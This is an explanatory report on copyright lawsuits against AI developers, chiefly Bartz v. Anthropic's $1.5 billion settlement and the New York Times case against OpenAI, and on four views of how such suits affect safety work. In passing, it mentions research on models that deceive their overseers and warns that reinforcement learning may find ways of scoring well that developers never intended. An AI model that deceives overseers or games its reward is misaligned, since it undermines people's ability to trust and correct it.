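# Copyright lawsuits against AI developers and their effect on safety work

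## The lawsuits, the law they turn on and what counts as safety work

Since 2023, authors, newspapers, music publishers and picture agencies have sued the companies that build large AI models, mostly in US federal courts, for copying their works without permission. The defendants include frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models) such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One case, Bartz v. Anthropic, settled for $1.5 billion, the largest settlement ever in a copyright class action. Another, which combines the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft with about a dozen similar ones, awaits a decision by a judge in Manhattan.

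These suits concern copying, not the danger of the models. But they target companies whose staff do much of the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. A developer being sued might give that work less money and attention, redirect it, strengthen it by accident or leave it unchanged. The effect depends largely on what courts have held developers liable for, because a company has most reason to change the conduct that costs it money.

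### Safety work and user protection

In this report, safety work means a developer's efforts to prevent severe harm from its models, whether through misuse or the models' own behaviour. It includes testing whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, researching whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and guarding trained models against theft. It does not include user protection, which means looking after individual customers' privacy, their mental health and their children's accounts. One team may handle both, and some technical measures serve both, but a rise in spending on one is poor evidence of a rise in the other.

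Copyright disputes make the distinction harder to maintain because the parties use safety terms. Lee (2025), a law professor testifying before a US Senate committee, warned that a model which routinely reproduces protected text "due to insufficient guardrails" might lose its legal defence. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company's running public account of the case, quotes an executive on the "safeguards" that stop its models from replicating what they learned from. Both passages are about copying, and a company can build more guardrails of this kind without getting better at catching a dangerous model.

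On the same page, OpenAI presents its resistance to handing over users' chat logs as a defence of privacy, which is user protection rather than safety work. If the company assigned fifty engineers to strip personal details from chat records for a court, it would increase its privacy effort without adding to its safety work, which might shrink if the engineers came from a safety team.

### Fair use, damages and procedure

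US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and training a model involves a lot of copying. Judge William Alsup, who heard the case against Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, described the steps in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Engineers copied each chosen book from the company's library into a training set. They made a cleaned version without headers and page numbers, then converted it into tokens, the short numbered chunks of text that a model processes, which the training software copied repeatedly. Anthropic conceded that it could not practically estimate how many copies it had made. The authors who sued also contended that the finished model held a compressed copy of the text, and Alsup assumed for the purpose of his ruling that they were right. Storing training text so that a model can reproduce it nearly word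 for word is called memorisation.

Every one of those copies infringes unless the owner agreed to it or an exception covers it. Developers rely on fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work, with novels getting more protection than lists of facts;
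- how much of the work the defendant took;
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Judges have no formula for combining the four fair use factors. Most of the argument in the AI cases is about the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work. To assess purpose, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work and does not merely stand in for it. Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. The result for any given use is all or nothing, so a developer whose use is fair owes the owner no money for it.

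A developer that loses can owe a great deal because of statutory damages, which a copyright owner who wins may choose instead of proving actual losses. Congress has set the ordinary range at $750 to $30,000 per work. The ceiling rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the floor can drop to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. The number of copies doesn't matter, so a developer that duplicates one novel ten thousand times in training owes a single award for it. Only owners who registered their works with the US Copyright Office in time can claim statutory damages.

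Suing a large company may cost a single author more than even a strong claim would recover. A class action changes that by letting a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first certify the class, which means finding that the members' claims have enough in common to be decided in a single trial. Members who would rather sue alone can opt out.

In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and data. The internal messages that Alsup quoted against Anthropic came from the company's own files. A judge can also decide a claim without a trial, by summary judgment, if no material fact is in dispute. The side that asks for summary judgment must accept, for the purpose of the motion, the reading of the facts that favours its opponent.

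### Bartz v. Anthropic

Within weeks of Anthropic's founding in January 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library, or website that distributes pirated books. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). According to Alsup's order, Anthropic could have bought books from many sellers but wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", in the words of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

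Anthropic later changed how it acquired books. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. His team bought print books in bulk, often second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars and acquired millions of volumes this way. It kept the pirated files, including those it had decided never to train on again.

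In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic on behalf of a proposed class. Anthropic asked for an early summary judgment on fair use, before Alsup had considered whether to certify a class. It argued that it had copied the books only to train language models, so every copy it made along the way was fair use, including the original downloads. The writers answered that Anthropic had used the books at least twice, once to build a permanent general library and again to train particular models on selections from it. The number of uses mattered because a judge applies the four factors to each use separately. If there was only one use, a ruling that training is fair would also cover the pirated downloads.

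On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one without adding to the number of copies. But he agreed with the authors that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had kept those files whether or not it trained on them, so he did not accept that training explained why it had them. Anthropic had also resisted putting on record which copies it had used in training, and Alsup held the missing evidence against it.

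Judge Alsup left open whether a developer may download from a pirate site purely to train a model, and another judge could decide that question either way for other defendants. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces a passage in which he called the piracy of books available by other means "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even when the pirate immediately uses them for training and then discards them. But he added that he did not need that rule to decide the case, since Anthropic had kept its files. Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, therefore reads the order as not ruling on the question.

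The authors had proposed classes for the owners of pirated books and for the owners of books that Anthropic had bought and scanned. On 17 July 2025, Alsup certified only a class for the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). Those two collections had come with catalogues listing ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify published books, and Anthropic had used the catalogues to track what it held. This weakened its objection that nobody could work out which books it had taken or who owned them. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) reports that Anthropic also argued against a class because the potential damages were so large. Alsup rejected that argument, citing appeal court precedent that refusing a class on such grounds would defeat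 the purpose of class actions.

The parties signed a term sheet in August 2025, while Anthropic's request to appeal class certification was fully briefed but undecided. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic must pay a non-refundable $1.5 billion into a fund for 482,460 listed works and destroy the pirated files. In exchange, class members give up their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed works. They keep all claims about what its models produce and about its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners of unlisted works give up no claims.

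By April 2026 rights holders had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed works, an exceptionally high rate for a class action. Valid opt-outs covered just 1,802 works, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* mentions a group of lawsuits against Anthropic by about 100 authors and publishers who had left the class.

Three notices of appeal followed the approval, according to the same page. Law firms outside the court-appointed team filed two, on 19 and 20 August 2026, to dispute their exclusion from the lawyers' fees. A class member filed the third on 31 August, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things. It is the only appeal against the settlement itself, and the clerk told the class member to refile it in proper form. The administrator is preparing payments despite the appeals. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website announced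 a first round for the week of 23 November 2026, at about 70 percent of each award, with the rest to come after Anthropic's last instalment.

### Why the piracy claim produced the settlement

Multiplying the 482,460 works by the sum per work gives the amount Anthropic risked at trial.

| Sum per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Floor for an innocent infringer | $96 million |
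| $750 | Ordinary floor | $362 million |
| About $3,109 | The settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ceiling without wilfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Ceiling for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum award and about 2 percent of the maximum for wilful infringement. A 2 percent chance of the maximum award would alone have had the same expected cost as the settlement. Few companies would go to trial on those terms if they could avoid it, especially before a judge who had already written that they "preferred to steal" the books.

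The exposure looked even larger before the parties agreed on a list of works. Law360 reported that Anthropic told the appeal court the class threatened "hundreds of billions of dollars" in statutory damages. At $150,000 per work, even $200 billion implies more than 1.3 million works. Much of the drop from seven million downloaded files to the final 482,460 works came from excluding duplicates, works without a copyright registration and books without a standard number.

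A jury could have awarded far less than the highest figure in the table. When Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval, he noted that the ordinary minimum of $750 is also the most common award in copyright cases. A jury that chose it would have given the class less than a quarter of what it got in the settlement. Martínez-Olguín, overruling objectors who wanted more, pointed out that courts have seen a constitutional problem in multi-billion-dollar awards of statutory damages to large classes. A huge verdict might have been reduced on appeal or taken years to collect, and the authors could also have lost. Both sides therefore had reasons to settle, and the figure of $3,109 reflects the authors' risks as well as Anthropic's.

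Class certification turned a manageable claim into a threatening one. The three named authors had nine books at issue between them. The maximum damages for wilful infringement of nine books were $1.35 million, a trivial sum for a company with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue at the time. A class covering several hundred thousand works exposed Anthropic to far larger damages, with a trial due in December 2025. In July 2025, The Recorder, a legal newspaper, quoted one expert on "business-ending liability" and another, Avery Williams of the law firm McKool Smith, who expected that the potential damages might soon motivate Anthropic to settle, which it did the next month.

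None of this leverage came from the training claim, which was worth nothing unless an appeal court overturned Alsup's ruling that training was fair use. The terms of the class support this, since the owner of a book that Anthropic had pirated could claim about $3,000, while the owner of a book that Anthropic had only bought, scanned and trained on got nothing. Anthropic also stated in the settlement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. By Anthropic's account, then, it paid $1.5 billion over files it had not used to train those models. *Training on Trial*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, likewise traces the settlement to Alsup's finding on piracy.

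However, the release covers past training on the listed works as well as past piracy, so the settlement also protected Anthropic against a reversal of the training ruling, and part of the price may reflect that. Anthropic may also have settled for business reasons. How it weighed these considerations is not public. Still, if it had bought its books from the start, it would have faced no certified class or trial date in this case.

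The liability behind the Bartz settlement arose from downloads that a few people made in 2021 and 2022, not from how the models behave. Doing more testing for dangerous capabilities, or less, would not have changed it. The settlement can therefore affect safety only indirectly, through the company's money, data practices or habits.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

The cases against OpenAI are older than Bartz and have moved more slowly. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued the company in September 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build products that compete with it. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a dozen similar cases went to one judge, Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York, in April 2025. The consolidation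 lets one court manage discovery and decide common questions once, but the suits remain separate.

Stein dismissed some of the Times's claims in April 2025 and more on 6 August 2026, but the central claim, that copying articles to train a model infringes copyright, has survived. OpenAI presents the dismissals as proof that the suit is failing, though as the defendant it has an interest in saying so.

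On 4 September 2026 the main parties asked for summary judgment, each arguing that the undisputed facts entitle it to judgment without a trial. OpenAI filed one brief against the newspapers and another, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), against the authors. Microsoft, five news organisations and the authors filed their own motions.

The two sides describe those facts very differently. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training is transformative because the models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, by OpenAI's count, a search of 20 million chat logs found 24 verbatim reproductions, or about one in every 830,000 conversations. The publishers instead count the 10.8 million articles used in training. Both figures can be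 correct. If the infringement lies in copying articles for training, the rarity of verbatim output does not refute the claim, though it may bear on whether the copying hurts the newspapers' market.

Outputs could still matter more here than they did in California. Bartz and her co-plaintiffs never alleged that Anthropic's Claude service had given users infringing text, and Alsup noted that software filtered the model's outputs before they reached the public. Lee, who agreed with the result in that case, thought that even training a model might not be fair use if the model regularly repeats protected text, and the newspapers have every reason to make that argument.

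The authors' motion is closer to Bartz. The Authors Guild says the authors are asking Stein to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed by pirating books, by copying them for training and by "trading the books between them as currency". The New York court could therefore decide whether a developer may take books from a pirate site if it only wants to train on them, a question Alsup left open.

The sums could be larger than in Bartz but are much less certain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the news plaintiffs want damages for each article. At the $750 minimum, 10.8 million articles would come to $8.1 billion. That assumes that every article was registered in time and that a court would treat each as a separate work. US law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper issue may well be a compilation,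 so the total could be far smaller.

Stein has not ruled. He has allowed 56 outside briefs, and the US government has separately backed fair use. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), dated 24 November, reports that briefing in the authors' case is complete and that the court will next schedule a hearing. If Stein finds fair use throughout, OpenAI will owe nothing for training unless an appeal court reverses him. A split ruling like Alsup's could leave OpenAI in much the same position as Anthropic in the summer of 2025, cleared on training but still facing possible liability for how it got the books.

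### Rulings in other courts

No other ruling binds Stein, and those so far have reached different results. Two days after the Bartz decision, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same California district, ruled for Meta on training in Kadrey v. Meta, but on limited evidence. He suggested that authors who could show AI-written books flooding their market might win, and he let a claim proceed that Meta had passed on pirated files while downloading them. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, a federal judge in Delaware rejected fair use in February 2025 for a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The tool did not generate text, and the Third Circuit heard argument in the start-up's appeal that December. Europe has no general fair use rule. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised, in a first-instance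 judgment open to appeal. The same month the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v. Stability AI that an image model that stores no copies of its training pictures is not an infringing copy. Getty later got permission to appeal.

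## Four views of what copyright suits do to safety

The suits concern copying, so they can affect safety work only indirectly, and people disagree about how. Some campaigners hope the suits will slow the companies and give research on controlling AI time to catch up. A pessimist could argue that the suits take staff and attention away from safety work. An optimist could argue that they leave developers with records and tools that happen to help safety work. Some critics of the industry think the suits change almost nothing.

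The campaigners and their opponents have both argued their cases at length and in public, and the claim that the suits have little relevance also has named supporters. Crowding out and accidental benefit have no comparable advocates. The case for crowding out is an inference from the economics of incentives, and the case for accidental benefit draws on remarks that lawyers and privacy specialists made with copyright in mind.

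### A useful brake

By 2022, some people who feared advanced AI were discussing whether to pay for artists' lawsuits. They reasoned that every gain in capability leaves safety researchers less time to do their work. Developers had trained their models on huge amounts of text and pictures without licences. If courts required licences, the companies would have less data and would build weaker models. Artists angry about DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could hardly afford to fight a large company in a US court, but a wealthy donor could pay for them, as the investor Peter Thiel had paid for litigation against the news site Gawker.

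A year later Remmelt Ellen asked for money to do something similar. Ellen had co-founded AI Safety Camp, which helps people start safety research. He posted his request on the website Manifund under the title *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*. "Scaling" means building larger models with more data and computing power. Ellen argued that the researchers who had worked longest on controlling advanced AI had concluded they had made little or no progress, while the companies had advanced quickly. He said slowing the companies would give the researchers time to find a method of control or establish that none exists.

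Ellen preferred lawsuits to lobbying for several reasons. Court injunctions, he wrote, are "a time-tested method for restricting harmful corporate activity" and need no new laws or international agreements. A plaintiff has to prove a specific harm, which leaves less room for argument than a forecast of catastrophe. Regulation based on forecasts tends to give companies a large part in judging their own risks, and their lobbyists can weaken it, whereas in court a company can only try not to lose. He also hoped that paying for creators' cases would repair relations between the safety community and the artists, writers and AI ethicists who thought it ignored harms already happening.

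Ellen asked for $40,000 to pay himself for six months. With more money, he would fund one of several other items at $40,000 to $48,000 each, including preparatory research for a European copyright case and support for a man who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer. He warned that a badly prepared case might set a precedent that hurt later plaintiffs, and that details of the plans might leak to the companies.

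His plan began with copyright and other data claims because he thought violations were fairly easy to prove, particularly in the European Union. Suits over negligent uses of AI would come next, followed by suits over environmental damage. Ellen later compiled a list, *Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI*, which grew to fifteen cases, ten of them about copyright. He still expected more cases about workers' rights, product liability and the environment.

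One supporter of the proposal used a comparison to argue that people worried about extinction should back plaintiffs worried about their livelihoods. An environmental group wants to stop a coal power plant because of its carbon emissions. People who live nearby want to stop it because it will spoil their view, and the owner lacks proper planning permission. Moving the plant would satisfy only the locals. The environmentalists would still be foolish not to help, because the locals' lawsuit delays the project and costs the owner money, new sites are hard to find, and the owner may give up.

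This comparison depends on what the plaintiffs will accept. If the locals accept payment for their spoiled view, the plant keeps running. Another participant in the debate, who also feared extinction and welcomed the existing suits, objected that a royalty could satisfy most creators without making AI any less likely to kill everyone. The Bartz settlement fits this objection well, because Anthropic paid and agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

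Ellen answered that creators want companies to ask for their consent as well as pay them. A writer with the right to refuse can keep a book out of the training set, which is closer to what safety campaigners want. But the Bartz class did not win that right. Alsup had already held that a company may train on books it buys, even if their authors object.

Critics also thought the courts were too slow. In 2023 one of them doubted that any case would end within a year, and expected OpenAI to prolong appeals until after the most dangerous systems had arrived. The plaintiffs in Bartz settled in about a year but waited almost another year for final approval, and Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) still called it the first major AI copyright settlement. The New York Times has waited nearly three years for a decision on its central claim. Ellen replied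 that the alternative, a worldwide pause agreed between governments, would take even longer. Diplomats took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, while many lawsuits can run at once, each with only a few parties.

Timing is a further problem, and it has no such answer. Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened. This works tolerably for copying, which goes on for years and leaves evidence, but poorly for a model that becomes dangerous suddenly, perhaps before its developer has released it.

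#### Alienating people inside the companies

Some safety advocates opposed the plan because they wanted to keep their influence with developers. One warned that nuisance suits would put off sympathetic employees and convince them that safety advocates were acting in bad faith, while probably causing the companies only minor inconvenience. J C, a commenter on Manifund, asked how taking companies to court could cause less conflict than working with them. J C thought cooperation had earned safety advocates trust, a hearing for their arguments and some direct power over decisions. Ellen answered that suing companies is "business as usual" and that years of cooperation had failed to prevent an arms race.

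The objection is strong against donors who pay for suits but much weaker against the suits themselves. The New York Times sued OpenAI to protect its own business, and an OpenAI engineer has no reason to blame safety researchers for that, but might well blame them if it came out that safety donors had financed the case. The dispute between Ellen and J C is therefore mostly about tactics and does little to settle how the existing suits affect safety work.

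A participant in the 2022 discussion objected on principle, arguing that anyone who wants to ban such models should campaign openly for a ban. Some legal scholars dislike the tactic too. *Can Copyright Survive AI?* (González Salmerón, 2025) quotes Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley: "I just don't like copyright law being used for non-copyright purposes." She thought some of the suits were motivated by a desire to destroy the models.

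#### What a licensing rule might do

Several critics doubt that the right companies would be hurt if plaintiffs won and developers had to license everything they trained on, though they accept that somebody would be.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US digital rights group that sides with developers on fair use. It argues that a licensing requirement would limit competition to companies that already own a large store of data or can afford a deal with one that does. Settlements could have much the same effect without any ruling, because EFF also argues that privately negotiated licences favour the best-funded companies and those that arrived first. EFF put the market for licensed training data at $2.5 billion, with OpenAI and Google among the buyers. The technology writer M.G. Siegler reacted similarly to the Bartz settlement, asking in *A Cynical Read on Anthropic's Book Settlement*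 who else could afford to pay $1.5 billion.

An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, warns that the largest copyright owners are also very big companies. Using copyright to weaken the technology giants would strengthen one group of large companies against another, which is an odd way to promote competition.

The effect of fewer competitors on safety is harder to predict. A rule that stopped start-ups but spared OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would do nothing about the models most likely to cause severe harm. But with fewer companies competing, AI development might be slower, and a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. EFF's argument shows that licensing would be a bad way to slow the leading companies, though someone who worries mainly about the number of competitors could accept the whole argument and still want licensing.

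US courts also have no power over a developer in a country that ignores their rulings. Participants in the 2022 discussion expected licensing to help developers abroad and encourage American ones to move. Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* makes the same point about national power, warning that hasty judgments risk handing China the lead in AI. The safety argument also assumes that the developers who gained would be less careful than those who lost ground. That may be true, but it is a separate claim from the one about American leadership.

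The least obvious worry is that a shortage of licensed text would push developers away from text prediction and towards reinforcement learning. Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. It can learn this way from far less human text, but it may also find ways of scoring well that its makers never wanted. Some participants in 2022 had this worry because they thought text predictors were much safer. One replied that the most likely route to very capable AI was a large language model combined with reinforcement learning. Developers have since taken that route without first losing their text in court, so the suits can hardly be given much of the blame.

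Participants in the same discussion anticipated the division that Alsup later made. One pointed out that downloading a pirated book infringes copyright whether or not the downloader then trains a model. Another replied that the violation is therefore separate from the model. If courts keep to that division, a developer can comply by buying its books, as Anthropic began to do in 2024, and the suits slow it only to the extent that buying them takes time and money.

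### Crowding out

Some fear that copyright suits will lead AI developers to shift staff from safety to copyright, because a company can face a billion-dollar verdict over copyright but no financial penalty for failing to run a safety test. This fear rests on a general result about incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) derived for employers and workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

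Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which were not. The economists' model shows when the opponents are right. An agent, such as a teacher, chooses how much effort to give two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The principal, such as a school, can measure only the first task, and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit measured. The agent puts effort into the measured task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. The other task earns nothing, so the agent does it only as far as it is worth doing for its own sake.

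The effect of a higher α on the unmeasured task then depends on C₁₂, which is how much doing more of one task adds to the cost of doing a little more of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes that compete for the same attention, so a higher reward for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and the higher reward increases effort on both.

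To apply this to a developer, let t₁ be the days a month that a team of engineers spends on copyright compliance, such as tracing where training text came from. Let t₂ be the days it spends testing models for dangerous abilities. The reward α is whatever a day of compliance saves the company in expected damages. Suppose the team's cost is:

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂ + 5t₁ − 10t₂

The term 5t₁ means that the team finds compliance a chore, and −10t₂ means that it wants to do some safety testing anyway. In this example, k is C₁₂. The team picks the amount of testing that minimizes its cost, which gives t₂ = 10 − k·t₁. Without a lawsuit, it does ten days of testing and no compliance work. The table shows how many days of testing remain once a lawsuit leads the team to do some compliance work.

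| Days of compliance | Testing if the tasks compete (k = ½) | Testing if they are unrelated (k = 0) | Testing if they help each other (k = −½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

When the tasks compete, each day of compliance reduces testing by half a day. This happens if, say, both jobs need the few engineers who understand how the company assembles its training data. When the tasks complement each other, each day of compliance adds half a day of testing, perhaps because a catalogue made for the lawyers also lets the testers find every document about pathogens. A reward of 3 per day is then enough to get four days of compliance, compared with 13 per day when the tasks compete.

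Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be when the principal cares about both tasks and cannot measure one of them:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of one more unit of each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measure is σ². If the agent doesn't mind risk, r is zero and only the top line matters. In the example C₂₂ is 1, so the right reward is B₁ − k·B₂. Suppose a day of compliance is worth 28 to society and a day of safety testing 30. The reward should be 28 − 15 = 13 if the tasks compete, which is less than half of what compliance is worth by itself, and 28 + 15 = 43 if they help each other.

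Copyright damages contain no such adjustment. A jury that sets statutory damages considers the infringement, not the work the defendant's engineers might otherwise have done. On the crowding-out view, this makes the penalty for copying too high relative to the penalty for neglecting safety, even if it is right for the copying alone.

In an extreme case, the best reward for a measurable task is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who could pay a builder a bonus for finishing on time. The owner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, the job is worthless without attention to detail, and time spent on one is taken from the other. The owner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus. Applied to copyright, this would mean that owners recover nothing, which few people would accept. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to a milder remedy, which is to reward the neglected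 task directly if someone can measure it. A developer that had to pay for poor safety testing would have less reason to move its testers to copyright work.

The model fits a whole company less well than a single worker. A teacher has a fixed number of hours, but a developer can hire more people and retain outside law firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong incentive for the first cannot distract the second. A company with a separate legal department has already partly done this. Lawsuits could then crowd out safety work only through the resources that legal and safety staff still share, probably money, senior managers' time and the few engineers who know the data.

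The size of the burden also matters. A Lawfare article calls copyright suits an "existential threat" to leading American AI companies. A company facing such a threat might well take resources from its safety teams. But the article is about competition with China, and its author had reason to stress the danger.

### Accidental benefit

A developer has to know what it copied to defend itself in a copyright suit. Alsup held the gaps in Anthropic's evidence against the company, so other developers now have a reason to keep better records. Safety researchers could use these records to find which sources contain detailed virology protocols and keep them out of a model, or to check whether a model's bad behaviour resembles behaviour in its training text.

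Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), a law firm's analysis, draws part of this conclusion. It presents the case as a lesson in the importance of "robust compliance strategies" for AI developers. The firm also expects plaintiffs elsewhere to treat $3,000 per work as a starting point in negotiations, which would keep up the pressure to comply. But the firm means compliance with the law, and a company with an excellent system for buying books may still test its models poorly.

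*Balancing innovation with fairness*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, comes closer to linking copyright and safety. It notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists transparency as a property of trustworthy AI systems. Transparency about training data also helps copyright owners who want credit and payment, so a developer that published its sources to satisfy them would meet part of a broader standard for trustworthy AI. But a list of sources reveals little about what a model can do, and the abilities that worry safety researchers may come from combining thousands of harmless documents.

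Output filters are another possible overlap, since a program that checks answers for copied song lyrics runs at the same point as one that checks for bomb-making instructions. After the New York Times sued, some commentators also expected the suits to give developers a reason to fund interpretability, research into what the parts of a model do. A judge might ask OpenAI whether its model could reproduce protected articles and, if so, whether the company could prevent it. A company that doesn't understand how its model works can't answer with confidence. An engineer who could find the part of a model that represents a cartoon character could suppress it, and might later do the same with knowledge of nerve agents.

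However, developers have easier ways to satisfy a judge. They can filter a model's outputs and leave the model as it is, or, as another commentator on the Times case proposed, train a second model on the first one's answers. The second model would lose most of the memorised text but keep most of the abilities, including the dangerous ones. The lawsuits help interpretability research only if these shortcuts fail.

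Discovery is the remaining route, since it reaches material that no safety researcher could demand. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a suit by authors in California, a court ordered the company to produce a complete English-language training dataset. But little of this material has to become public. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the court let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications under seal and told the parties to file an updated security plan against cyber breaches. In the New York Times case, the plaintiffs could inspect ChatGPT's source code only under secure conditions. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts learn the most from such disclosures, and they are looking for evidence of copying. A company that expects its files to end up in court may also write less down, which would hurt its own safety researchers.

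Nobody quoted here was trying to prove that copyright suits make dangerous models easier to detect. The mechanisms are plausible, and any of them may have worked somewhere, but supporters of this view still need to produce a case in which a record or tool made for a copyright dispute helped someone prevent severe harm.

### Little relevance

Pete Furlong makes the clearest case that copyright suits matter little to AI companies. He is a policy analyst at the Center for Humane Technology, a US group that advocates changing technology companies' incentives. Furlong (2025), in *$1.5 Billion Speed Bump*, points out that Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in the week the parties proposed the Bartz settlement. The settlement payment was less than 1 percent of that valuation. He compares it with the $5 billion fine that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook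 in 2019, which was about a tenth of the company's annual revenue. Facebook's share price rose because investors had feared worse. Furlong thinks AI companies probably regard such payments as "little more than a speed bump on the road to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

Furlong concludes that successful suits do nothing to make companies "design more safely". He wants stronger accountability for the industry and thinks large settlements give companies cover to keep lobbying against it. His complaint is about both user protection and safety work, which he doesn't separate.

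Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* (2025) supports his point about money, describing Anthropic as rich enough to have kept fighting. But a company's valuation doesn't show how much cash it has. The settlement was about 12 percent of the $13 billion Anthropic had just raised, which is a significant share. A sum can also be small for a company and still large compared with what it spends on safety.

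Furlong also relied on Alsup's worry, expressed at an early hearing, that Anthropic would get "a clean bill of health going forward" in return for paying. The final terms were narrower, since class members kept their claims over later conduct and over what the models produce. The settlement therefore left more pressure on the company than Furlong expected, although that pressure still concerns copying.

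The second reason for indifference is that copyright law doesn't deal with safety, which would remain true however large the sums became. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell whom González Salmerón also quotes, has argued that nobody should use copyright to protect against dangerous content, because "Copyright was not built for that." Whether a model was trained on licensed or pirated books doesn't determine whether it can help somebody make a weapon, and a company can eliminate its copyright liability without running any safety tests.

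Some people doubt that the suits slow development. The LessWrong forum question *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines?* received the answer that they have no significant effect and may speed development very slightly by giving developers a reason to work on simulated data. The analogy was to two game-playing systems from Google's DeepMind. AlphaGo first learned from human games of Go, while its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became stronger. On this view, a developer deprived of some text would find another source of training data and might end up better off. But games have clear rules and winners, so a program can generate unlimited practice and score it reliably, which is much harder to do for history or medical advice.

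Furlong and the Lawfare article that described an existential threat can't both be right about the size of the burden on the same company, but they may be right about different cases. Furlong was looking at a settlement that had already reduced the risk to a known sum. Before settling, Anthropic faced maximum damages of more than $70 billion on the works that ended up on the list. A small company might not survive a sum that a large one can raise in a week. Furlong's claim of little relevance is therefore strongest for the richest developers once they know what they owe.

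### The facts that divide the views

The argument that lawsuits act as a brake on AI development depends mostly on whether developers can replace the text they pirated. If they can buy, scan or generate enough, even a string of victories for authors will delay them by only weeks or months. Otherwise, courts have real control over the pace. The argument also depends on which companies slow down, because a delay at Anthropic alone gives safety researchers little extra time if OpenAI, Google and developers abroad carry on as before.

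The crowding-out view depends on whether the people and money used in a lawsuit come from safety work. Evidence that a developer took engineers from a safety team to prepare datasets for a court, or postponed safety tests because its managers were busy with depositions, would strongly support the view, while evidence that outside lawyers and newly hired staff did the work would count against it. A fall in safety spending after a settlement would be weaker evidence than it might seem, because a company may cut safety for commercial reasons in the same quarter.

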